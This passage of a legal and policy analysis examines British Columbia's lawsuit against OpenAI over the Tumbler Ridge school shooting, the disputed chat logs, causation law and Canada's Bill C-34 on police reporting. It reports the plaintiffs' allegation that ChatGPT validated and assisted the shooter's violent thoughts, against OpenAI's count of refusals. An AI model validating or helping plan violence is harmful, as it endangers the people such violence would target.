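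The Canadian Press reported that the 8 December release would exclude conversations about weapons and explosives. The blog Bot Mutiny reported that it would exclude the entire exhibit containing the complete logs. Bot Mutiny is a less established source and misdated the province's lawsuit, but it linked to the order and described it in more detail, so its version is probably right. If so, the public was due to get the passages the plaintiffs had chosen to quote and the arguments around them, but not the full conversations.

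Counting from 3 December, the order gave the parties until 10 December to discuss the complete logs and until 17 December to file a joint request about what should remain sealed. Corley denied Dow Jones's motion as moot, meaning her order had left nothing in it to decide. She did not rule that the publisher was wrong, so it could presumably try again if much of the full record stayed secret.

Sealing limits what the public can read, but Corley and the parties can still read everything. Outsiders could find it hard to assess the most serious accusation, that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help, because it may depend on passages about weapons that the parties are allowed to remove.

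### Two readings of the same conversations

The plaintiffs say ChatGPT validated and assisted with the shooter's violent thoughts. They also allege that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. The published excerpts support the general claim about validation but do not show what changed after the updates.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs have "selectively" quoted and characterized the conversations. Its motion to dismiss says ChatGPT refused the shooter more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

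OpenAI also disputes the claim about the updates. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said ChatGPT gave the shooter a series of "safe-completion" responses, in which the model tries to answer only the harmless part of a risky request. The shooter then complained about the newer models and threatened to switch to another company's AI. After that, OpenAI said, the shooter's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

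The shooter's complaint is good evidence for OpenAI, because someone who found the new models more permissive would have had less reason to leave. But it shows only how the shooter felt about some of the replies. The models could have become stricter about one subject and looser about another. Testing the plaintiffs' claim would require comparing ChatGPT's answers to similar requests before and after each update.

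TechCrunch noted in its report on the motion that OpenAI has not necessarily denied that ChatGPT wrote the passages the plaintiffs quote. OpenAI argues that the passages are unrepresentative and that it had no legal duty to warn the police in any case.

These factual disputes should carry little weight at this stage, when Corley has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. But an exhibit attached to a complaint becomes part of it, so the province made it easier for OpenAI to quote the logs in response when it attached them in full. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), a case brought by investors in a drug company, the Ninth Circuit warned judges not to use such documents to settle factual disputes against the plaintiff. Corley can therefore read the logs for context, but she should not dismiss the case just because she finds OpenAI's account of them more persuasive.

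### What 1,800 refusals can tell us

If OpenAI's number is accurate, ChatGPT's safeguards worked on many occasions, and it would be wrong to describe the chatbot as constantly encouraging the shooter.

It does not show how well the safeguards worked overall. For that, OpenAI would need to reveal how many requests ChatGPT should have refused:

*refusal rate = requests refused ÷ requests that called for a refusal*

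The table uses invented totals to show how much this matters, assuming exactly 1,800 refusals, all of them justified.

| Requests that called for a refusal | Refusal rate | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| 6,000 | 30% | 4,200 |
| 20,000 | 9% | 18,200 |

Even a 90% refusal rate might not help OpenAI much. If ChatGPT refuses four of a user's five requests for the same dangerous information, the refusal rate is 80%, but the user still gets the information. One detailed answer about a weapon could also matter more than hundreds of refusals to write violent stories. A jury would need to read the replies in which ChatGPT didn't refuse and decide how harmful they were.

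The number of refusals also depends partly on whether a safe completion counts as a refusal, a partial answer or neither. The published summaries of the motion leave out how OpenAI counted refusals, whether it included both accounts and what subjects the refused prompts covered.

The 500 recommendations of professional help are similarly limited as evidence. They suggest that ChatGPT often detected distress and responded sensibly, but a single reply can recommend a therapist and still validate a violent idea. Some of the recommendations may also be in replies that OpenAI also counted as refusals.

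The numbers could also help the plaintiffs, because more than 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected requests it should not answer. If most of the refusals came from the second account, the plaintiffs will ask why so many did not lead to a human review. Bond reported that OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting. That could mean OpenAI did not know the account belonged to a banned user, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations.

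Even after a 90% fall, a heavy user could still be using ChatGPT often. Someone who had been sending 300 messages a day, for example, would still be sending up to 30. The fall also doesn't show what the remaining messages contained. Follman reported that the shooter was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack.

It is also unclear whether the shooter carried out the threat to switch to another AI model. If so, another company may have records of conversations from the months before the attack that neither side in the San Francisco case has described publicly.

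## Would a call to the police have prevented the shooting?

British Columbia wrote in its complaint, as quoted by Weichel, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is hard to deny, but the province must prove that a call in June 2025 probably would have prevented the attack.

To prevent the shooting, a call would have had to reach the right officers, and they would have needed to take it seriously and have the legal power to act. They would then have had to remove the guns or get the shooter into effective treatment, and the effect would have had to last eight months, until February 2026. The public evidence supports the early steps fairly well. It is much weaker on the guns and on whether the effect would have lasted, partly because the RCMP has not explained where the main weapon came from. The province's claim is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that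 it is more likely true than not.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

Canadian courts decide causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness, which is called the but-for test. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a B.C. man was driving an overloaded motorcycle too fast in the rain when a tyre deflated, and his wife suffered a brain injury in the crash. The trial judge held him liable for adding to the risk, even though she could not prove that driving more carefully would have prevented the crash. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial because adding to the risk was not enough. It also said that judges can use common sense to infer a cause without scientific proof.

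California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for two causes that were each enough on their own, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. OpenAI's not calling the police could not have caused the shooting on its own, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

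*Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) shows how difficult it can be to prove that a precaution would have prevented an attack. Three men attacked a delivery worker at a California apartment complex with broken gates and a history of crime. She sued the owners for not hiring daytime guards. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim because she could not show that guards or working gates would probably have stopped the attackers, who might have lived there.

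Courts in both places also generally refuse to compensate for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If a call to the police had a 40% chance of preventing the attack, the plaintiffs would get nothing for the failure to call, rather than 40% of their losses. But they do not have to prove causation yet, because on a motion to dismiss they only have to allege a plausible connection.

### Would the police have taken a report seriously?

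A report would probably have reached the right officers. OpenAI had considered calling the RCMP, so it evidently knew the user was in Canada. It also found the second account once the shooter's name was public, which suggests it could link accounts to a name. OpenAI seems to have had no direct contact at the RCMP, but a delay of a few days would hardly have mattered in June.

The police already knew the shooter. Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commander in B.C., said officers had gone to the home several times over the years because of mental health concerns. They had apprehended the shooter more than once for assessment, sometimes taking the shooter to hospital, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The FBI alleges that the shooter spent time in an institution after setting a bedroom on fire, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge*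 (2026). Island Social Trends, a small local site, reported that the shooter had received psychiatric care in Prince George.

This history could help the plaintiffs, because officers who knew it should have found a warning about mass killing much more alarming. But it could also help OpenAI. Officers might have treated the report as one more mental health call about someone they had already taken to hospital, especially if they were receiving many reports from AI companies.

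OpenAI could have given the police evidence that the shooter was thinking about killing strangers. It is not publicly known whether the police had heard anything similar before. Three days after the attack, the B.C. RCMP said in its *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that it was reviewing all earlier police and professional contact with the shooter, but it has not published the results.

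### What could officers have done?

Under B.C.'s Mental Health Act, police can take someone to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. Officers can rely on what other people tell them. One doctor's certificate allows a hospital to hold the person for up to 48 hours, and a second extends this to a month, which doctors can renew. (CTV News gave the first period as 72 hours, which is Ontario's rule.) Violent messages to a chatbot might not have been enough by themselves for police to take the shooter to a doctor, but if officers had visited, what the shooter told them could have been.

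Police can also seize guns under section 117.04 of the federal Criminal Code if they have reasonable grounds to think it unsafe for someone to possess them. They normally need a warrant, unless the danger makes it impractical to get one. They then have 30 days to apply for a hearing, at which a judge can order the guns forfeited and ban the person from having weapons for up to five years. If the police miss the deadline, they generally have to return the guns.

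Since Parliament changed the law in 2023, anyone can ask a judge for an emergency order to remove a dangerous person's weapons for up to 30 days. A related order can require someone living with that person to store guns elsewhere. The second order might have suited the shooter's household, because the mother held a valid firearms licence.

Police could also have sought a peace bond, a court order that can ban weapons and impose other conditions for up to a year. A judge can issue one without a conviction or a named victim, but must find reasonable grounds to fear serious violence.

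The police therefore had enough legal powers. Whether they would have had enough evidence to use them would have depended on what OpenAI sent and what officers found when they followed up.

Police intervention can work well, as a case in Prince George shows. Police there found a woman with a loaded shotgun and what looked like a shotgun hole in her window, according to North Shore News. They took her to hospital under the Mental Health Act instead of arresting her, and she stayed for 30 days. But those officers saw physical evidence of danger, which police in Tumbler Ridge might not have found.

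### Would they have removed the guns?

McDonald said police had already seized guns from the shooter's home about two years before the attack, then returned them after the lawful owner, whom he did not name, petitioned for them. The shooter's own licence had expired in 2024, he believed, and must have been a minor's licence because the shooter was not yet 18. It would not have allowed the shooter to own guns.

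Lawyers were surprised that the owner got the guns back. Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, told Global News that owners very rarely get guns back in such cases, particularly when a young person is involved. Edward Burlew, who practises firearms law in Ontario, said he had recovered guns for owners when the person detained was someone else, but only under strict conditions, such as a combination safe or storage outside the home. He questioned why the authorities had not banned the shooter from having weapons after the seizure. The RCMP would not tell CTV whether there had been a ban.

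Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP firearms specialist, said that problems with seizures and court deadlines could have led to guns being returned when they should not have been, but he offered this only as a possible explanation (CKPG Today, *A warning unheeded*, 2026). Court documents that might settle the matter were under seal in February (Global News, *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history*, 2026). News organizations later went to court and obtained hundreds of heavily redacted pages about the case (MacMahon and Holliday, *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*, 2026).

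A second seizure would have helped only if it included the guns the shooter later used. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school and did not know where it came from. It had also never seized the shotgun it believed the shooter used at home. That shotgun was unregistered, but that does not mean it was illegal, because most ordinary rifles and shotguns in Canada do not need to be registered.

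The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) reports that the FBI's October complaint against James Bryant, the alleged co-conspirator, includes chats in which the shooter allegedly planned to use a semi-automatic SKS rifle that police had confiscated and returned. This does not necessarily contradict the RCMP's statement that the main gun was never seized, because police recovered two guns at the school and did not say the same of the other. The shooter may also have changed plans. The RCMP still refuses to identify the weapons.

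According to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026), Bryant also told officers that the shooter had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe and hidden them in a bedroom. If the guns were already in the house in June 2025, a search might have found them, but if the shooter got the main gun from somewhere else months later, emptying the safe would not have prevented that.

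### Would the effect have lasted eight months?

Most emergency powers would have expired long before the shooting in February. A month in hospital from late June would have ended in late July, and so would a 30-day weapons order. Only a longer weapons ban, a peace bond or continuing treatment could have lasted until then.

The FBI says the shooter and Bryant talked daily in the six months before the attack, or from about August 2025. They allegedly planned it over the chat platform Discord, according to KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026).

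OpenAI can argue that the plan took shape after its June review, with help from someone the company knew nothing about. The plaintiffs can answer that June was the best time to step in, before these daily conversations began. Both arguments seem reasonable, and which is stronger depends on how settled the shooter's intentions were in June.

The effect of a later warning would have had less time to fade before the shooting. If OpenAI had caught the second account in January 2026 and reported it, police might also have found the messages to Bryant. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI should have caught that account, but causation could be easier to argue than it is for June.

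### How several likely steps can make an unlikely result

The chance that every step would have worked can be estimated by multiplying each step's chance of working, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The figures below are assumptions, not estimates from evidence.

| Step | Middle view | Police history helps the plaintiffs | Police history helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report reaches local officers | 95% | 95% | 95% |
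| They take it seriously | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| They have legal grounds to act | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| They remove the guns or secure effective treatment | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| The effect lasts until February | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| **The call prevents the attack** | **32%** | **55%** | **26%** |

Each step in the middle column is more likely than not, but the call still fails to prevent the shooting about two times in three. The five steps would need to average about 87% each for the call to have an even chance of preventing it.

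The other two columns draw different conclusions from the same police history. According to one, officers knew the shooter well enough to see the danger and would have pressed for a lasting ban. According to the other, police had already tried apprehension and seizure, and neither had worked for long.

The method can be unfair to the plaintiffs if it leaves out other ways the attack could have been prevented. Suppose there was a 50% chance that police would remove the guns, and a 40% chance that treatment would have worked if they did not. The chance that at least one worked is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%. A visit might also have frightened the shooter into giving up, or led the mother to move the guns. Jurors are unlikely to do this arithmetic, but OpenAI's lawyers could easily make the same argument in words.

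### Does someone else's wrongdoing excuse OpenAI?

A defendant can sometimes escape liability by arguing that a later event, such as a crime, was the real cause of the harm. In California and Canada, this argument is difficult to make when the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. If OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter because of a threat of violence, the violence would not excuse OpenAI for failing to report.

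*Landeros v. Flood* (1976) is one of the plaintiffs' best precedents on this point. A California doctor allegedly failed to recognize that a baby's injuries came from abuse, and neither he nor the hospital reported it. The baby went home and suffered more abuse. The California Supreme Court let her sue them, and held that the later abuse did not automatically relieve them of responsibility. A different doctor eventually reported the abuse and the authorities took the baby into protective custody, which was direct evidence of what a report could achieve. State law also required doctors to report abuse, and no similar law applied to OpenAI.

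Mistakes by public bodies would not automatically free OpenAI from liability. If police wrongly returned a gun in 2024 and OpenAI wrongly stayed silent in 2025, both mistakes could have caused the deaths, provided that avoiding either one would have prevented them.

OpenAI has a better argument if the police would have failed again after a call. Suppose a resident dies in a fire in a building with a broken alarm and a locked exit. If the resident could not have escaped even with a working alarm, fixing the alarm would not have prevented the death. OpenAI could say the same about a call to a police force that would not have acted on it. The families could reasonably object that this lets the company benefit from other people's failures, but the usual causation test allows the argument.

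### The province's awkward position

To prove its case, the province needs to show that B.C.'s institutions would have responded well to a warning. OpenAI can then ask why those institutions did not stop the shooter with what they already knew. If the province admits that they had serious weaknesses, its claim that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting becomes less convincing. OpenAI has already cited policing, mental health treatment and schools in its attempt to move the other cases to B.C.

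The province's best answer is that OpenAI knew something police and doctors didn't. They may have known the teenager was troubled, but not that the teenager was asking a chatbot about mass murder. If their records show this, their earlier contact with the teenager would make OpenAI's silence look more important. The call would have added much less if the records show that officials had already heard similar threats.

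Several investigations could produce relevant evidence. In February, B.C.'s police watchdog, the Independent Investigations Office of BC, began assessing whether officers' "action or inaction" was connected to the deaths (*IIO Issues Statement on Investigation in Tumbler Ridge (2026-038)*, 2026). Its website later listed the case as open. It is unclear whether the office is examining the earlier gun seizure or only the police response on the day of the shooting.

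The chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest with a jury of five to seven people (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). It will examine how mental health and public safety systems work together and how the shooter obtained the guns (CFJC Today, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Baidwan also wants it to look at how people in crisis get help in small and remote communities (CJDC-TV, *Coroner's inquest announced into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

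The Tumbler Ridge inquest may take a long time. A jury in Surrey gave its findings on the shooting death of a 15-year-old 21 months after he died (BC Coroners Service, *Verdict at Coroner's Inquest*, 2026). It recommended that officials consider making crisis information easier to find in an emergency and having young people's safety plans record guns kept at home. Similar recommendations after Tumbler Ridge could expose gaps in B.C.'s systems, but they would not establish whether a call from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting.

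The criminal investigation could delay the answers further. In May, B.C.'s public safety minister, Nina Krieger, said it was in its final stages and that there would be no criminal process, according to The Canadian Press. But in July the B.C. RCMP said charges were still possible, in its *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026). When US authorities arrested Bryant in October, an FBI official said the bureau would probably withhold information if the RCMP thought releasing it could harm the Canadian investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI describes arrest of Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect* (2026).

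### How a court would divide the blame

A California jury assigns each wrongdoer a percentage of fault, even if some are not part of the lawsuit. In *Collins v. Plant Insulation* (2010), a case about a shipyard worker's asbestos disease, an appeals court held that jurors could assign a share to the US Navy even though the family could not sue it. OpenAI could ask jurors to assign shares to the RCMP, a health authority or Bryant. It would have to prove that they were legally at fault, not just that they might have prevented the attack. Police who returned guns on a judge's order, for example, would have a good defence.

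California generally lets a plaintiff recover all of its financial losses from any one wrongdoer, reduced by its own share of the fault. The province could be partly at fault through the police, because B.C. law makes it liable for wrongs committed by RCMP officers serving as the provincial force.

Suppose the province proves $40 million in recoverable losses, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the shooter, 15% on OpenAI, 10% on Bryant and 15% on the province. Under California's rule, the province could collect 85%, or $34 million, from OpenAI. Under B.C.'s ordinary negligence rules, a plaintiff who is partly at fault can collect from each defendant only that defendant's share, so OpenAI would pay $6 million. If B.C. law applied, even a small finding of fault against the province could therefore cost it most of its award.

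The families could lose money because of the province's fault, even though they do not share it. Under California law, OpenAI would owe only its own share of their non-financial losses. If evidence about the police persuaded jurors to move 15 percentage points of fault from OpenAI to public bodies, a parent whose non-financial loss the jury valued at $10 million would get $1.5 million less from the company. The parent might be unable to collect that money from those bodies in a California court.

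## When should an AI company have to report a user to the police?

B.C. wants Parliament to decide when AI companies must call the police, whether or not the province wins its case in San Francisco. Parliament had passed no such rule by early December 2026. The main federal proposal, Bill C-34, would create a regulator to advise companies on when to call, but companies would still decide.

There is a good case for requiring an AI company to tell the police when its trained reviewers conclude that a user may really kill someone, even if the user has not set a date. A duty to report every suspicious conversation would be much harder to defend, because nearly all the users reported would be harmless.

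### What British Columbia wants

Two weeks after the shooting, Eby asked the federal government for a "clear and transparent threshold" for reports to police, according to iNFOnews' *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. He argued that a threshold would protect companies as well as the public, because a company following the law would not have to worry about privacy complaints.

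Before Ottawa introduced its bill, Glumac called in a Government of British Columbia release for "clear reporting thresholds when serious safety concerns or credible risks are identified". He did not mention imminence, so he seemed to want a lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. But he did not say how much evidence a company would need, how quickly it would have to act or what the penalty for not reporting would be.

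In the same release, Sharma focused on her call for minimum safety standards for young people. She had travelled to Ottawa to press Solomon and Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, on the issue.

Her September letter, which also went to Justice Minister Sean Fraser, was about the Criminal Code. In her statement, as the Rossland Telegraph published it, she said that people who profit from AI services should answer for "any criminal actions that can appropriately be traced back to them". That seems aimed more at what a chatbot does than at a company's failure to call the police.

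A reporting duty could still have consequences in criminal law. Under the Criminal Code, failing to act can amount to criminal negligence only if the law required the accused to act and the failure showed wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives or safety. If Parliament required companies to report dangerous users, prosecutors could use that duty against a company whose failure to report showed such disregard.

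After an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992, Parliament later amended the Criminal Code to create a legal duty for people who direct others' work and to make it easier to convict organizations. A similar change now would not apply to OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids convicting anyone of something that was not a crime at the time.

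### What OpenAI changed

In June 2025, OpenAI's test for reporting a user to the police was whether there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes similar wording from an OpenAI policy statement. The company handled suicide and self-harm separately, by directing users to help.

OpenAI's published threshold has hardly changed. In April 2026, OpenAI still wrote that it called the police when conversations pointed to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But a conversation can now meet that test without the user spelling out a plan.

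OpenAI says it would now report to police the account it banned in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Its reviewers must therefore read "imminent" loosely, although the published wording doesn't suggest that. Global News asked the company exactly when it had changed its criteria and got no answer.

Besides direct contacts with Canadian police, O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous. OpenAI would also periodically review its detection software's thresholds. That could matter as much as the referral rule, because human reviewers mostly see what the software flags.

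An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm Solomon's statement that the company would apply its new standard to old cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but neither her letter nor the April post gives the number of users OpenAI has referred for threats of violence. The company does publish a count of its child sexual exploitation reports. It sent about 75,000 to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2025.

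### What Bill C-34 would require

In February, Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not do so "very quickly", The Logic reported. At the time, ministers were planning two bills, one on privacy and one on online harms. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, used Tumbler Ridge to argue that the online harms bill should cover chatbots.

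Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission would supervise large social media and chatbot services, and could audit and fine them (Government of Canada, 2026).

Clause 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what to send and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

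Clause 17 sets a low threshold: it requires only a suspicion that there is a risk, and the danger does not have to be imminent. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), a case about a police search of an air passenger's luggage, the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reasonable suspicion concerns the possibility of a crime, while reasonable belief concerns its probability. If OpenAI's reviewers saw what the plaintiffs allege they saw, the shooter's account would easily have met the clause's test.

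But the Commission would have to write the guidelines, and companies would not have to follow them. The table shows how clause 17 fits with the bill's other rules for chatbots.

| Clause | What it would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Confirms that companies don't have to search for harmful content | Regulations could require tools that block uploads of child sexual abuse material |
| 17 | Makes the Commission publish guidelines on notifying the RCMP | Companies could ignore them |
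| 51 | Makes a chatbot interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people | It does not involve the police |
| 52 | Makes companies take any further steps that regulations require in such cases | There are no regulations yet |
| 58 | Makes companies give the Commission their criteria for calling the police, "if any", and the number of calls | The public version must leave out the circumstances of each call |
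| 88 | Sets the maximum penalty for a violation at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | Not following a guideline is probably not a violation |

Clause 52 might allow the government to make police reports compulsory later by regulation. Such a regulation would fit the clause's wording, since calling the police is one way to "address" a user's stated intention to kill. A company could argue that Parliament had already dealt with police reports in clause 17 and chosen to make them voluntary.

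Even voluntary guidelines could matter in a lawsuit. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), a motorcyclist's tyre caught in railway tracks that ran along a city street. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the railways' compliance with safety regulations was relevant to whether they had been careful, but did not settle it. A judge could likewise use the Commission's guidelines to help decide what a careful AI company would have done.

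The bill also has gaps. A social media company that takes down content inciting violence would have to preserve it for a year, which gives the police time to ask for it, but the bill has no matching rule for chatbots. The duties on social media companies would not apply to private messages, so they would not have covered the alleged planning on Discord if it took place there in private messages.

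The House of Commons debated the bill over three days in October, and its heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that on 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. Much of the argument was about a proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and how to define hateful content.

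In testimony published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist told the committee that the bill left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission, which does not exist yet. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler reports that a digital-rights group also asked MPs to make the Commission more independent. The Commission's independence would matter for police reports because whoever writes the guidelines would largely decide how much private conversation reaches the RCMP.

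Sharma said the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The obvious shortfall for B.C., which is suing OpenAI for not calling the police, is that the bill would still leave such calls optional. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose value depends on the details, in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

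### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Since 2011, Canadian law has required internet companies to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using or has used their service to commit an offence involving child sexual abuse material. Companies do not have to look for the material, and nobody can sue them for a report made in good faith. C-34 would keep this duty, but does not appear to give similar protection to companies that report a potential killer.

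A reporting rule is easier to write for child sexual abuse material than for violent messages. Having or sharing the material is already a crime, software can match files against known images, and a reviewer has to judge only what a picture shows. A violent message may be legal, and the reviewer has to predict what its writer will do.

Companies make mistakes even with the easier task. In 2022 The New York Times described how Google had reported a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

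The European Union imposes a broader duty. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The EU wrote this rule with websites and social media in mind, and a chatbot may not count as a hosting service. But the rule shows that a legislature can require companies to report future violence without requiring them to search for it.

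A Canadian duty to report could cover threats to life, as the European rule does, but require reasonable belief instead of suspicion, as Canada does for child sexual abuse material. It could also protect companies that report in good faith, which would give them the security Eby promised.

### The case for a duty

The main argument for a duty to report is that an AI company may know about a threat that nobody else does. A neighbour who sees a threat in a public post can report it to the police, but nobody outside the company is likely to see one typed to a chatbot. Fraser said ministers needed to understand "what conversations are taking place that law enforcement is currently blind to".

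Competition between companies is another reason. A company that calls the police may lose users to one that promises never to do so, and it has to pay for reviewing difficult cases. Requiring every company to follow the same rule would reduce that disadvantage.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told iNFOnews that the police should investigate when a company has real concerns about people's safety, even if the threat is not imminent. But she said a duty to report every suspicion would be "just not workable", because the police could not handle the volume and the reports would include a lot of harmless behaviour. According to Laidlaw, the federal government dropped the idea of mandatory reporting in 2021 after strong opposition.

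### How many reports would be false?

The problem Laidlaw describes arises because attackers are very rare. When a company screens a very large number of people for them, even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not attackers.

OpenAI has more than a billion users, according to Kwon's statement in MobileSyrup. The other figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose that 100 of a billion users will attempt a serious attack in the next year and reveal something about it to ChatGPT. Suppose also that the company's software flags 90% of those 100 users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

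The software would flag 90 attackers and about a million other people:

*share of flagged users who are attackers = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.009%*

If the company reported everyone its software flagged, only about one report in 11,000 would concern a real attacker.

Suppose human reviewers read the flagged conversations, recognize 80% of the attackers, and mistakenly judge 1% of the other users dangerous. A stricter rule would also require signs that an attack is imminent, and among the users judged dangerous, only half of the attackers and 2% of the others would show them.

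| What the company reports | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Other people reported | Reports that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 90 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Everyone the reviewers find dangerous | 72 | 28 | 10,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Only those who seem about to act | 36 | 64 | 200 | 1 in 7 |

Human review makes by far the biggest difference, removing 99% of the false reports while missing only 18 attackers. Requiring the threat to be imminent removes most of the remaining false reports, but also misses another 36 attackers, half of those the reviewers had found.

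Those 36 could include people who are months from acting and have not chosen a date. The police may have the most time to help or disarm these people. An imminence rule is therefore worst at catching the kind of case the plaintiffs describe in Tumbler Ridge.

The effect on the police depends on the number of reports as well as the share that are correct. If 2.5% of the users were in Canada, Canadian police would receive about 25,000 reports a year under the first rule, 250 under the second and six under the third. They could probably cope with 250 a year, even if more than 99% concerned people who would never attack anyone.

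Dropping the imminence requirement would lead to 9,800 more false reports worldwide and 36 more reports of real attackers. If about a third of those 36 reports prevented an attack, which is close to the middle estimate for Tumbler Ridge, they would prevent about 12 attacks, or one for roughly every 800 false reports. Many people would accept this if a false report led to a conversation with a trained officer, but fewer would if it brought armed police to the door.

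The result also depends on the number of attackers. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, about one in 15 of the reviewers' reports would be correct. Nobody outside the companies has the data to replace these assumptions with real figures.

### Privacy and the fear of asking for help

In February, before C-34 existed, Geist opposed lower reporting thresholds in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He argued that making chatbot companies liable for what they fail to report would encourage them to watch their users more closely. The same logic could extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and eventually to almost everything people write. He wanted companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make each year, and thought the government should develop uniform rules if the standards proved too strict.

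Supporters of a duty can reply that OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read some of them. A duty limited to what reviewers have concluded would require no new monitoring. But it could lead companies to review more, for fear of missing something, or less, to avoid having to report. Parliament could reduce the risk of companies reviewing less by setting minimum standards for review, though that would raise Geist's concern about surveillance again.

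The constitution is another reason to keep any reporting duty narrow. The Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. Forcing companies to search private conversations on behalf of the police would be much harder to justify than requiring them to report a danger they had already found.

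A duty to report might also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before they tell a doctor, but might say nothing if they feared being reported to the police. There is some evidence for this concern from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across US states and reported in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided treating dangerous people. But state homicide rates change for many reasons, and findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots.

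Users already run some risk that OpenAI will report them to the police under criteria they can't fully see. A clear public rule might reassure them that violent thoughts alone won't get them reported. The crisis measures in C-34 could also help, because they would give distressed users a person to talk to whether or not anyone calls the police.

### Who would bear the mistakes?

False reports would probably affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that automated tools for detecting abusive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. Tools for predicting violence, which the study did not test, could make similar mistakes with slang, song lyrics or writing in a second language.

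People with mental illness face a particular risk of being reported by mistake. A common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder is unwanted thoughts of hurting someone, often a loved one. People who have these thoughts are usually horrified by them and rarely act on them. But software or a hurried reviewer could mistake a description of such a thought for a threat.

A mistaken report can have serious consequences. In 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman from B.C., during a wellness check. The officer said she had approached him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him.

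Better handling of reports could reduce these risks. OpenAI already asks mental health experts to help with difficult cases, and a law could require companies to do so. Reports could also go to a specialist police unit before local officers visit anyone. Vancouver's Car 87 programme pairs a police officer with a mental health nurse, but a town as small as Tumbler Ridge is unlikely to have a team like this.

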